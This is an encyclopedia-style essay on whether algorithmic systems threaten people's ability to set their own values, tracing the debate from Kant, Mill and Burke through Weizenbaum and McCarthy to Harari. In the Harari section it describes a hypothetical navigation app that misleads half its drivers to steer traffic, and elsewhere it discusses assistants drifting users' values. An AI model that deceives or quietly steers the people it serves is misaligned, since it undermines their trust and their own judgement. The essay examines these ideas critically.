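# Algorithmic systems as a threat to the human capacity to set meaning and values: the argument and its main objections

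## What the argument claims

Algorithmic systems are software that ranks, scores, recommends or answers by a computed procedure. Examples include phone feeds, credit-scoring programs and chatbots built on large language models (models trained on text to produce text). Philosophers, historians and computer scientists have argued that such systems threaten people's capacity to set their own values, and that people ought to keep this capacity. Setting values here means deciding what is worth wanting, doing or caring about. It does not include deciding how to get what one already wants, much of which people have long left to maps, calculators and timetables without regret.

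The argument exists in several versions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicts a general transfer of authority from people to data-processing systems, while the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a narrower case about "value capture", in which people take over a ready-made metric as their own value. Most versions share a structure, which runs as follows:

1. People increasingly ask algorithmic systems which goals are worth having, as well as how to reach them.
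2. If a person takes such answers without being able to weigh and revise them, the source of the answers determines that person's values.
3. It is bad, for the person or for society, when an algorithmic system determines people's values.
4. So there is reason to keep judgements about what is worth having or doing in human hands.

The conclusion is fairly modest. It gives only a reason, which other considerations can outweigh, and the four steps don't rule out asking a chatbot for advice. There is also a gap between steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is about people who ask, while step 2 is about people who accept the answer and cannot weigh it. The argument supports its conclusion only to the extent that these are the same people.

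### Where the objections strike

Step 1, that people ask machines which goals to have, is a factual claim that depends on evidence. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude chatbot, examined about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and personal finance made up 76% of these requests. Ethics and spirituality had their own categories, and neither ranked near the top. The 6% figure could overstate how often people ask which goals to have, because someone who asks "Should I take the job?" may already know what she wants and be asking only about means. It could also understate it, because the study left out requests for opinions in general terms, and a person who asks whether ambition is a good thing is surely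 asking about values.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer measure. It used a language model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025, including on how far users handed moral judgements over to the chatbot. Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations reached the severe level, where a user systematically outsources such judgements ("I only trust your ethical guidance"). The study detected no case in which a user's value judgement had become distorted. But detection relied on signs in the conversation such as regret, so it could miss users whose values had shifted smoothly and who regretted nothing. As for "increasingly", Sharma and colleagues did see worrying patterns of all kinds grow more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations that users had chosen to submit as feedback, and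 the mix of people submitting them may have changed.

The best-known objection is to step 2, not to the facts. People have always taken their values from parents, churches, schools and newspapers, and hardly anyone concludes that these sources run their lives. Two points in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) support the objection: nobody governs herself free of outside influence, and a person who follows advice has still judged for herself that she should follow it. The same entry also describes someone whose education took away her ability to question her own attitudes, so that her "programmers" would govern her. Step 2 includes the clause about weighing and revising to distinguish these two cases, and the dispute is then over which of them describes the users of feeds and chatbots.

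*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) gives one reason to place them nearer the programmed pupil. Language models encode preferences, derived from training and corporate design, about what counts as a good outcome or a reasonable action. Users who treat the output as neutral information may adopt those preferences without noticing them, and so without weighing them. But failing to notice a preference is a weaker condition than being unable to weigh it, since a warning might be enough to make the user notice. The paper also argues that human oversight of machines in general depends on whether people have the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest an output. That seems the right test for step 2 as well, and a person could fail it when relying on a priest as easily as when relying on a program.

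Step 3 has a personal and a social form. For the personal form, *AI as IA* (2025), which discusses using AI to enhance human thought, imagines someone who systematically defers to a moral AI adviser on serious choices and can only repeat its reasoning. This person has arguably failed to develop an important part of themselves. For the social form, *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns that a small number of developers could nudge the values of whole populations in the same direction.

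The promise of better moral advice counts against both. The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out the case a proponent might make: people respond more to one identifiable victim than to statistical lives, and they discount the future, so an algorithm that corrected for this might direct their concern better than they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* mentions the milder hope that AI advisers could make people better by their own standards. It cites a 2023 comparison in which readers valued ethical advice from a machine about as highly as advice from a human, though this does not prove that the advice is right. A defender of step 3 has to reply either that machine advice is not better or that correct values are worth less to a person who has not worked them out.

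The step to the conclusion raises another difficulty. *AI as IA* holds that considerations of autonomy are the same for human and artificial advisers. If so, the personal form of the argument supports keeping one's judgements one's own, but gives no reason to prefer a newspaper columnist to a chatbot. To support its "in human hands" conclusion, the argument needs a relevant difference between human and artificial advisers, possibly the concentration of influence.

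This argument often appears alongside a different worry, that AI will reduce the supply of meaningful activities. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, argues that people whose jobs disappear may lose meaning that hobbies and family cannot replace, because their identities formed around that particular work. He explicitly sets aside the idea, which he takes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, that relying on AI could mean surrendering the human task of self-creation. That idea belongs with the four steps. A person can face either problem without the other. For example, a laid-off machinist may have no doubt about what matters in life, while a busy lawyer may let a chatbot settle whether the law is worth her time.

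### What "determine" can mean

A system might determine values by causing people to value something, by making claims about value that people believe, or by making something valuable by decree.

An algorithmic system can change a person's preferences without making any statement about value. In a 2026 lecture at the University of Oxford's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus gave the example of a person who spent half an hour on cat videos without ever meaning to. A recommender system (software that chooses which items a person sees) drew the person in with one cute clip after another. Koralus called this preference drift in miniature, and it happens without anyone in the example coming to believe anything new about the worth of cat videos.

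A person who believes a system accepts that something is right or worthwhile on the authority of the system's output. Philosophers call this moral deference when the source is another person. Sharma and colleagues describe some users who told the chatbot "you know better than me". But accepting a judgment doesn't always change what a person cares about. A man may accept a chatbot's verdict that he ought to care more about his health and still not care.

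Decree is the strangest of these relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* contrasts a diamond's composition with its price. A diamond would still be made of carbon if everyone thought otherwise, but one worth $1,000 would be worth more if everyone thought it was. An algorithm could make something valuable by decree only if value, like price, depended on what people think. Even then, one algorithm's verdict might not be enough, since a single appraiser can't fix a price. Step 2 requires only causation or belief, which are much easier to find in the world, although talk of machines "deciding what is good" suggests decree.

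### Autonomy

Defenders of step 3 usually say the person loses autonomy, which means governing one's life by values one has reflected on and can revise. In a University of Oxford lecture, Koralus distinguished autonomy from agency, the ability to take effective means to one's ends. AI adds to agency. He argued that the gains grow as people bring AI in higher up their chain of judgement, until at some point they have switched on "autocomplete for life" and the judgement is no longer theirs.

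Where that point lies depends on the theory of autonomy, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy calls one family of theories coherentist. On these accounts, a person governs herself when her motives fit her higher-order attitudes, such as her desires about which desires should move her, wherever those attitudes came from. An addict who does not object to the addiction counts as autonomous, and so does someone who got all her ambitions from a feed and is content with them. Another family of theories requires that a person be able to evaluate her motives by reasoning and adjust them in response, which is the ability mentioned in step 2. A coherentist can therefore reject step 2, or at least deny that anyone has lost autonomy through it.

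Accounts of autonomy also differ on whether it limits the content of a person's values. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts two views. On one, an autonomous person may hold any values she has come to accept for herself. On the other, she must be able to correct her values by objective or fully reasonable standards. The more demanding view is awkward for critics of machine advice, because it implies that an adviser that helped a person see where her values were mistaken would add to her autonomy.

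### Three views of what value is

Moral realism is the view that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks. On this view, moral claims report facts, and at least some of them are true. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) requires only that some moral claims be true, and treats independence from human thought as an extra commitment that some realists make.) For a realist, setting one's values means finding out what is good and committing to it. No person or machine can make cruelty good by declaring it so, but people could believe a machine that is wrong about what is good. A machine could also correctly contradict a user's mistaken moral view.

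Subjectivism is the view that a moral claim reports the speaker's attitudes. "Stealing is wrong" means something like "I disapprove of stealing". On this view, setting values amounts to forming attitudes. A system that changes what a person approves of therefore changes which moral claims are true when she makes them, which leaves less difference between causing values and decreeing them. She may still object to the change beforehand, based on her current attitudes.

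Constructivists about value hold that what is valuable depends on what agents would endorse from their own practical standpoint. Some answers about value are better than others, but they result from proper reasoning and do not exist independently of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes two versions, which have different implications for algorithms. For Christine Korsgaard, people confer value on their ends when they deliberate, and every rational agent who reflects properly arrives at the same basic moral principles. On this version, a person sets values by reflecting, and nobody else's output can replace that reflection. For Sharon Street, the content of a person's reasons depends on the evaluative starting points she happens to have, so a system that shaped those starting points early enough would also shape her reasons.

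### The daughter and the job abroad

Suppose a woman is offered a good job in another country, and her father, who lives near her, is becoming too frail to manage alone. She consults an algorithmic system, and its role in her decision can grow in stages.

At first the system supplies facts, such as the salary after tax, the cost of home care, the usual course of her father's illness, and the price of flights home. She weighs them herself. False or badly selected facts can still mislead her, but her mistake is then about the world, and she can correct it without changing what she cares about.

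Next she asks it to rank the options. A ranking needs weights, whether or not anyone states them. Suppose the system scores the job 9 out of 10 for career and 3 for family, and staying 4 for career and 9 for family. If career carries a weight *w* and family the rest, the job totals 3 + 6*w* and staying totals 9 − 5*w*. With equal weights, staying ranks first, by 6.5 to 6. With a weight of 0.6 on career, the job ranks first, by 6.6 to 6. The order changes when *w* is about 0.55, but if she sees only the finished list, she does not know that anyone chose a weight. Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, classifies uses of language models by how much judgement the user delegates and how much control she keeps over the knowledge the model draws on. By that measure she has delegated a good deal of judgement, although the request looked clerical. She could take most of it back by asking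 for the weights and changing them.

Then she asks what matters most, and the system answers that her father's last years will not come again and a career can wait. This is safer than the ranking in one respect, because the system states the value judgment openly and she can argue with it. If she argues and is then persuaded, the view may well be hers. Koralus made the same point about good philosophical conversation, which can change a person's view and still leave it her own. If she can only repeat the answer when her brother asks why she stayed, step 2 describes her. There may also be no fact about what matters most for the system to report. The philosopher Ruth Chang, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI ethics, holds that some hard options are "on a par", and that it still matters which one a person picks because she makes that option hers for the future. On that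 view, even a perfectly informed adviser would leave the daughter with a choice to make.

In the last version, the system began influencing her long before she asked. For years her feed has shown her people thriving in foreign cities, and a chatbot has praised her ambition whenever she mentioned it. She now wants the job badly, asks only for facts, and receives accurate ones. Anyone who looked only at that conversation would think it was the harmless case. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns of this sort of drift, in which assistants lead people away from their original values towards thinner aims that are easier to optimise. It describes the loss as one of self-government and of a "self-authored life".

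But the claim that she has drifted must specify what she drifted from. Her wish to look after her father was also shaped by influences she didn't choose, including how he raised her and what her neighbours expect of daughters. She can ask whether she still endorses either wish once she knows where it came from. Step 2 applies to her if years of feeds and praise have left her unable to ask this about the job.

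## Who should set a person's values? The dispute from Kant to Weizenbaum, 1784 to 1976

Long before anyone built a computer, philosophers argued about whether a person may leave judgements of value to priests, books or tradition. The dispute extended to computers in the 1960s and 1970s, when each side had already developed most of its arguments.

### Kant and Mill on borrowed judgement

In his 1784 essay *What is Enlightenment?*, Immanuel Kant defined enlightenment as release from "tutelage", the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. He called tutelage self-incurred when its cause is a lack of resolution rather than reason. He gave the example of a person who need make no effort because a book understands for them, a pastor has a conscience for them and a physician decides their diet. He blamed laziness and cowardice, which he said also make it easy for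 others to set themselves up as guardians.

Of the three helpers, only the pastor clearly sets values. The physician mostly advises on how to stay healthy, which the patient already wants. Kant grouped them because he objected to the follower's idleness, whatever the subject. Read strictly, his objection would condemn much sensible reliance on experts. On a milder reading, people may consult anyone they like as long as they keep thinking.

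The rest of the essay supports the milder reading. Kant expected an officer on duty to carry out orders and a clergyman to teach his congregation what the church believes, but the same clergyman could publish his doubts as a scholar. On this account, people need other people's arguments to think for themselves. Kant thought that few people could escape tutelage alone, but that a public free to argue in print almost certainly would.

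In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill focused on custom rather than guardians. He wrote that anyone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the ape's faculty of imitation, whereas choosing a plan takes observation, judgement and self-control. He gave three reasons for not simply following custom. The experience behind a custom may be narrow or misinterpreted. The custom may be sound but unsuited to the person. And even when it is good and suitable, someone who follows it merely because it is the custom develops none of the faculties that choosing exercises.

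The third reason matters most here because it applies even when the guidance is excellent. Mill admitted that a person might be guided onto a good path without ever choosing, and asked what his "comparative worth as a human being" would then be. He imagined automatons in human form that built houses, tried cases and said prayers, and thought that replacing living men and women with them would be a considerable loss. This is an early form of the reply that correct values are worth less to a person who has not worked them out himself. A reader who cares only about good outcomes can reject it. Evidence could confirm or refute Mill's supporting claim that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use.

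He also saw that custom can shape what people want as well as what they choose. He complained that many of his contemporaries had no inclinations of their own to give up, because it never occurred to them to want anything except what was customary. The daughter whose feed had long praised life abroad might be in the same position.

### Values as human creations

Kant believed that reason gives every person the same moral law, so that people who think for themselves will agree on the essentials. Friedrich Nietzsche rejected the basis for this agreement in *Thus Spake Zarathustra*, whose first part appeared in 1883. His prophet Zarathustra teaches that valuing is creating, and that human beings gave themselves all their good and bad rather than receiving it "as a voice from heaven".

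The creators in that chapter are mainly peoples, though readers often take it as a call for each individual to invent values. Nietzsche holds that a people needs its own values to survive, that these must differ from its neighbours', and that individuals became creators only later. He thus gives self-rule its boldest slogan while conceding that most people have lived by values that others made.

Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) applied a similar idea to one person's decision in *Existentialism is a Humanism*, the text of a lecture he gave in Paris in October 1945. During the German occupation, a student had come to him for advice. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in England to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his mother lived with him, apart from his father, and he was her only consolation.

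No doctrine settled whether Sartre's student should stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. Christian teaching required him to love his neighbour, but didn't specify whether that meant his mother or his fellow fighters. Under Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, either choice was wrong, since he would be using the fighters if he stayed and his mother if he left. He could not rely on his feelings either, because only staying would prove that he loved his mother enough to stay.

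Sartre then argued that asking for advice does not avoid the choice. Some French priests collaborated, some resisted and some waited to see who would win, so a person who picked one to consult already knew more or less what advice he would get. The student likewise knew Sartre would tell him that he was free and had to choose.

### Can anyone hand over a choice of values?

Sartre's remark shows that people are responsible for their choice of adviser, but that they have also chosen the advice only when they could predict it. A student who went to a priest in the Resistance had more or less chosen the Resistance. Someone who visits a stranger with a reputation for wisdom, and resolves to do whatever he says, has chosen how to decide without knowing what she will be told to do.

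In the same lecture, Sartre described a Jesuit who had met one failure after another in his youth and took them as a sign that God wanted him in the religious life. He could have taken the same failures as a sign to become a carpenter or a revolutionary. The person who receives a sign has to interpret it. Much the same is true of advice, which the listener can also refuse at any point before acting on it. So nobody can hand over the choice of their values once and for all, but a person can come close by accepting every answer they are given.

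Sartre's argument is harder to apply to defaults that a person did not choose. A woman may read a newspaper because her parents took it, or see a ranked feed because it came with the phone. She did not pick this adviser and could not have predicted its advice, and she may not realise she is getting any. Sartre did say that not choosing is still a choice, but he added that one must know this, and she cannot turn down an alternative she has never noticed.

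Simone de Beauvoir's account in *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947) deals with this problem by making a default a person's own choice only once she learns that people made it and that she could have something else. Until then, it can shape her values without any choice on her part, and Sartre's argument gives no reason to think otherwise. De Beauvoir wrote that children take the values around them as fixed, while adolescents discover that customs, ethics and values come from "uncertain creatures" like themselves and that they must now help make them. She did not blame people, such as the slaves of earlier centuries, whose situation gave them no means of even thinking against it, but she held that anyone who fails to take a way out once it appears surrenders freedom.

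### Burke and Durkheim on inherited values

Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), defended the reliance on others that Kant had attacked six years earlier. He was writing against revolutionaries who hoped to rebuild society from first principles. Burke feared letting people live on their "private stock of reason" because he suspected that each person's stock was small, and he thought they would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". That capital consisted largely of prejudices, by which he meant judgements that people hold before examining them. He argued that prejudice makes good conduct habitual and lets people act quickly in an emergency, when someone reasoning from scratch would hesitate.

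Burke's argument for prejudice is stronger than the word now suggests. Many people have tested an old custom in many circumstances, and nobody lives long enough to repeat the tests. But a custom may have lasted only because it suited those with the power to keep it going. Burke praised thinkers who examined prejudices to find the wisdom hidden in them. He reported that they seldom failed, but he said little about what to do when they did.

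A century later the French sociologist Émile Durkheim tried to explain why inherited values have such a hold. A moral rule differs from a preference because people feel obliged to follow it as well as drawn to it. Durkheim argued that only society could give a rule both qualities, since society is greater than any individual and also forms each individual from within. On his account, believers who revere a god's commands are revering their own society's authority in symbolic form. He thought individualism had the same source, and in an 1898 essay, written during the Dreyfus affair, he defended respect for the individual as the common religion of modern societies. If he was right, people inherit even the idea that they should think for themselves.

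This explains why people feel bound by moral rules, but it does not show that they should obey them, since a whole society can support a cruel rule. In his lectures on moral education, Durkheim made room for judgement by counting autonomy as one of the three elements of morality, alongside discipline and attachment to groups. By autonomy he meant that people should understand the reasons for a rule and accept it for those reasons.

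The two sides were therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Mill called it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before one's own birth, and he wanted the young to be taught the results of human experience. Burke wanted somebody to examine those results. They still disagreed about whether each adult must do some of the examining. Mill thought so, while Burke was content for a few people to do it slowly on behalf of everyone. Burke's trust in inherited rules also depended on many people having contributed to them. A new rule with a single author lacks that basis for trust, which matters for anyone who uses his argument to defend reliance on algorithms.

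### ELIZA and its users

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. According to *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), ELIZA scanned each sentence from left to right and looked up every word in a dictionary of keywords, some of which outranked others. It then split the sentence according to a pattern attached to the chosen keyword and built a reply from the pieces. Weizenbaum gave the example "I am very unhappy these days". A listener who understood only "I am" could still ask, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" "Everybody" outranked "I" because people who say "everybody" usually mean someone in particular, so the program could ask whom the user had in mind.

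The best-known set of patterns, called DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which a participant can pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

Users' reactions startled Weizenbaum. Berry recounts that people quickly became emotionally involved with DOCTOR and addressed it in intimate terms. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists, including Kenneth Colby at Stanford, hoped to develop such programs into automatic therapy. Later writers gave the name "ELIZA effect" to the tendency to credit computers with more understanding than they have.

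ELIZA mostly returned users' own words as questions. It offered no advice and did not set anyone's values. The episode does suggest that people will confide in a program even when they know it is one, and someone who confides in a program may be readier to take its advice. But this evidence is anecdotal, and people can trust a program as a listener without letting it decide what matters.

### Weizenbaum's case

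Weizenbaum set out his conclusions in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The Social Science Research Council's summary of the book highlights its distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed. Choosing is the product of judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. In the case of the daughter and the job abroad, working out the ranking from given weights would be deciding, while settling how much weight to give her career relative to her father would be choosing.

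In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes at length in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even reach correct ones, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He held that the limits on their use are ethical and can be stated "only in terms of oughts". He added that since nobody yet had any way of making computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom.

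Weizenbaum also rejected particular uses of computers. One of his tests, which the education writer Stephen Downes quotes and finds weak, was whether the mere idea ought to disgust "every civilized person". His example was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. He put in the same class any plan to replace a human function that involves respect, understanding and love, which would include therapy by DOCTOR. Disgust is a poor guide where people differ, as they did over Colby's work. Weizenbaum also wrote, in a passage that Goodreads' *Computer Power and Human Reason Quotes* reproduces, that his moral judgements had no force except on himself. That is hard to reconcile with a rule about what every civilised person should feel.

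### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who led Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent in his 1976 review, "An Unreasonable Book", which later opened his collection *Defending AI Research*. His colleague Bruce Buchanan was kinder in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought that even readers who already understood computers could use the book's challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

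McCarthy accepted that computers should not do a task that no person should do. Weizenbaum agreed, and Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls him offering computer scientists almost the same rule at a conference. They disagreed about tasks that people should do but computers perhaps should not, with therapy as the main example. McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist if it cured people.

Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, but does harm in the process. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that the resulting image of what a person is would badly harm human culture. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, objected to the word "cures", arguing that lobotomy does not cure anyone if it destroys essential parts of the personality.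 He proposed to debate whether computer psychiatry would be immoral if it were subject to the usual medical tests for efficacy and side effects, though he thought it premature to build such a program and supported no existing candidate.

McCarthy seems to be right about harm to patients. If machine therapy taught people to see themselves as objects, a careful trial could detect that harm and count it against the treatment. A trial could not easily detect harm to the wider culture, because a change in how everyone thinks about human beings would affect treated and untreated patients alike. But Weizenbaum presented that wider harm only as his belief. His own observations also fit it poorly, since ELIZA's users seem to have felt that someone was listening to them rather than that they were objects.

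The two men also disagreed over who might end up telling others how to live. Weizenbaum had written that people who know who and what they are need not ask what they should do. McCarthy found this menacing, because somebody would have to judge who had such self-knowledge. He had seen encounter groups, a form of group therapy then in fashion, ask people who they were and reject every answer. This baffled Weizenbaum, who had meant that nobody needs a priesthood or "expert" guidance on moral questions. McCarthy accepted that Weizenbaum did not intend to be a judge, but said that vague sayings of this kind attract would-be priests. He preferred to ask "what should I do" and "what do I want to do", which he could at least try to answer for himself. Both men shared Kant's dislike of guardians, but Weizenbaum worried about experts and their machines, while McCarthy worried about moralists, especially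 any who wanted the power to approve research.

### Which arguments depend on the limits of machines

In a draft review, McCarthy took Weizenbaum to be saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum denied having said this. In his book, he saw no way to set an upper limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, and he warned against calling something impossible merely because nobody yet knew how to do it. Some of his arguments still depend on there being limits to what machines can do.

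The argument from wisdom is that computers should not be given tasks that require wisdom while they lack it. This argument would no longer apply if someone built a wise computer. Current studies of moral advice from chatbots can help answer whether anyone has.

Weizenbaum also thought that a computer's intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs, however powerful it became, because a computer does not grow up as a human being. McCarthy pointed out that people without sight, hearing or speech come to see the world much as others do. The comparison is limited, since these people have human bodies, families and needs. A colleague at MIT who signed himself BEN (1976) made a better reply in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, arguing that a cultural gulf is a technical rather than a moral objection to machine judges. If the gulf produces bad judgements, that is a reason to reject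 the judge, but if the judgements are good, Weizenbaum still has to say what is wrong with their basis.

The distinction between deciding and choosing may mean that no program could ever weigh feelings along with facts, which is the sort of prediction about machines that Weizenbaum warned against. Or it may mean that choosing what to care about commits the person who chooses, and that no one else's output can make that commitment for her. This second reading is close to Sartre's view, and it would apply to a machine of any ability. It would apply equally to a wise priest, so it gives no special reason to avoid computers. Neither does what Weizenbaum called the book's main point, that no single way of seeing the world is sufficient, since he applied it to religion and politics as well as to computing.

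Weizenbaum's argument about responsibility does not depend on the limits of machines, and it applies more specifically to computers. In 1972, in a passage quoted by Berry, he warned that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves no basis for challenging it. Even if a court used a program that was always right, the defendant could be left with nobody to argue with. Human bureaucracies can also do this to people, and a law requiring a named official to give reasons and answer for each result would partly fix the problem. The fear about patients' self-image does not depend on the machine's limits either, since a better machine therapist would attract more patients. But it does depend on how people respond to being treated by a machine, and in 1976 Weizenbaum had little evidence of that beyond the users of ELIZA.

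## Harari and the shift of authority to algorithms, 2009 to 2026

By 2009 hundreds of millions of people relied on search engines, and the internet writer Clay Shirky proposed the term "algorithmic authority" for the standing they had gained. P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* reproduces his definition, in which people grant this authority when they choose to rely on an unmanaged process that extracts something useful from many untrustworthy sources, without any person vouching for the result. His examples included PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, and Wikipedia, where readers correct articles after publication.

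Shirky held that authority depends on agreement within a group. Madisonian's *Legal and Algorithmic Authority* quotes his description of an authoritative source as one that "you and other members of your reference group trust together". Older authorities rest on the same kind of agreement and can fail too. Madisonian's *Assessing Algorithmic Authority* notes that Shirky mentioned the poor performance of credit-rating agencies such as Moody's. Events can show that a credit rating was wrong, but Shirky admitted that some kinds of knowledge do not allow such checks, and he called them "epistemological potholes". The legal scholar Frank Pasquale replied that the potholes might be larger than the road, in a comment reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Frank Pasquale's Assessment of Algorithmic Authority*. Questions about what is worth wanting seem to support his point.

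In February 2013 the New York Times columnist David Brooks described "data-ism" as the rising philosophy of the day. Infostory's *Data-ism and Data Mania, 2013 and 1971* (2013) quotes his list of its assumptions, which are that people should measure everything they can, that data filters out emotion and ideology, and that data will help foretell the future. The first is a value judgement, which no amount of data could establish. Brooks did not commit himself to the philosophy. In *Another view?*, a syndicated version of the column, he answered "We'll see" to his own question of whether data would transform people's ability to predict and decide.

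### The argument of *Homo Deus*

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the word "dataism" a much larger meaning in *Homo Deus*, which appeared in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. According to a passage from the book that LitCharts quotes, dataism holds that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's value depends on what it contributes to data processing. Few people believe this, but the new creed makes familiar promises, which Harari (2016) listed in *The Rise of Data Religion*, a lecture at Cambridge, as happiness, peace, prosperity and even eternal life. His argument about authority therefore starts with people who want ordinary human things and come to think that algorithms can supply them.

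Harari's argument begins in medieval Europe, where people who wanted to know how to live asked God, usually through scripture or a priest. Over the last two or three centuries, he argues, humanism moved that authority to human feelings and free choices. *Homo Deus* (2017), the Carnegie Council's transcript of a talk he gave that February, contains several examples: voters decide who should govern, customers decide whether a car is good, and two men in love do nothing wrong if both feel good about it and they harm nobody else. This is a narrow version of humanism. Kant and Mill also wanted people to judge for themselves, but neither thought a feeling settles a question merely because someone has it.

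According to an extract from the book reprinted as *The religion of data*, life scientists have come to see organisms as biochemical algorithms. On this account, feelings are calculations rather than products of a mysterious free will, and evolution has refined them because ancestors whose feelings misled them did not pass on their genes. In a 2016 newspaper essay quoted in *On Dataism*, Harari granted that humanism had still made good practical sense, because no outside system could hope to understand a person's feelings better than that person did.

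Harari thinks this advantage is disappearing. With enough computing power and enough data about someone, especially from sensors on or in her body, an algorithm could predict her feelings better than she can. Harari used reading as his example. Amazon recommends books based on a customer's past likes and dislikes, and its Kindle e-reader records which pages she reads slowly and where she gives up. Face-recognition software could also record when she laughs or cries. Biometric sensors, which he thought in 2017 would probably be possible within five to ten years, would let Amazon record the emotional effect of every sentence.

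People then shift authority to algorithms because they trust what works. An algorithm only has to do better than the average person, which Harari considers a low bar because many people regret ten years later what they studied or whom they married. Drivers already follow Google Maps against their own instincts after once ignoring it and ending up in a traffic jam.

Harari expects algorithms to progress from oracles to agents to sovereigns. According to Shortform's *AI, Humanity, and the Future of the Species*, an oracle advises and leaves the decision to the person, while an agent makes decisions in pursuit of a goal the person has set. *Homo Deus* uses the navigation app Waze to explain how an oracle could become a sovereign. If every driver follows the app, sending them all down the one clear road would block it, so the app may have to tell only half of them that the road is clear. The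 app then controls the traffic, and drivers who think they are getting advice are carrying out its plan.

Oracles and agents of this kind leave the destination to the driver and choose only the means, which was never the main worry. The sovereign app, by contrast, makes a value judgement, because it decides whose journey matters more. Harari's larger examples are harder to classify. Someone who asks an algorithm whom to marry may want a forecast of how the marriage will go, or may want to be told what a marriage is for.

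### What Harari describes, predicts and endorses

Harari often speaks as a believer in dataism would, so readers can easily mistake him for an advocate. In the 2017 talk he told his audience to stop listening to their feelings and listen to Amazon and Google, and only the context shows that he was stating the creed. Asked about it in an interview with Noema, he replied, "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good." (The singularity is a point beyond which technology makes all present assumptions about humans irrelevant.) But he did not clearly oppose dataism either, and when the interviewer suggested that technical success would destroy human autonomy and dignity, he called that an open question. Harari gave reasons to expect that people would let algorithms determine their values, and largely left others to argue that this would be bad.

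Harari (2016), in *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, wrote that the shift of authority to algorithms "has already happened" in medicine. He cited the actress Angelina Jolie, who learned from a genetic test that she carried a dangerous mutation and had preventive surgery although she was not ill. Jolie trusted a calculation over her own sense of being well. But the test gave her a probability, and she still had to weigh it against the drawbacks of the operation, a decision she described in an account titled "My Medical Choice".

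Harari ended the 2017 talk by saying that he had outlined possibilities and "not forecasts", and the journalist John Thornhill (2016), in *Planet of the apps*, found the same caution in the book. Yet Harari had also told the audience that authority "is shifting". He seems to see a trend that is under way but whose outcome people can still change. He pointed to North and South Korea, which have used the same electricity in very different ways.

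Harari also told Noema there was a good chance that algorithms' supreme authority would be "just a myth", which people would believe and act on anyway. If so, people could defer to algorithms that understand them no better than they understand themselves. That makes his prediction easier to defend, because it no longer depends on how good the algorithms are. It also makes the prospect worse, because people would give up their own judgement for something no better.

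### The Facebook likes study

Harari relied on Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, for evidence that a machine can know a person well. The researchers collected 100-item personality questionnaires from 86,220 volunteers. They used computer models to predict the results from the volunteers' Facebook likes, and compared these predictions with judgements by the volunteers' Facebook friends. In the main comparison, which covered openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the correlation with the volunteers' self-ratings was 0.56 for the computer's predictions and 0.49 for the friends' judgements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

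In *Michal Kosinski*, a Stanford University article, Parker (2015) gives the figures that made the research famous. The computer needed 10 likes to outperform a work colleague, 70 for a friend or room-mate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. An average user had about 227.

These thresholds make the computer's lead sound larger than it was. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, as *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains in discussing an earlier likes study. By that calculation, the computer's predictions shared about 31% of their variation with the self-ratings and the friends' judgements about 24%, so both missed most of it. The friends were also at a disadvantage because they filled in a questionnaire of only 10 items, as Quartz's *Facebook data know you better than your own mother* pointed out.

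Patheos' *A Brief History of Tomorrow* (2017) quotes Harari's claim that with 300 likes the algorithm could predict "your opinions and desires" better than a husband or wife. The comparison with spouses concerned personality traits, and a high score for extraversion reveals little about whether someone wants children or a job abroad. The comparison also could not show that a computer knows people better than they know themselves, because it treated their own answers as correct.

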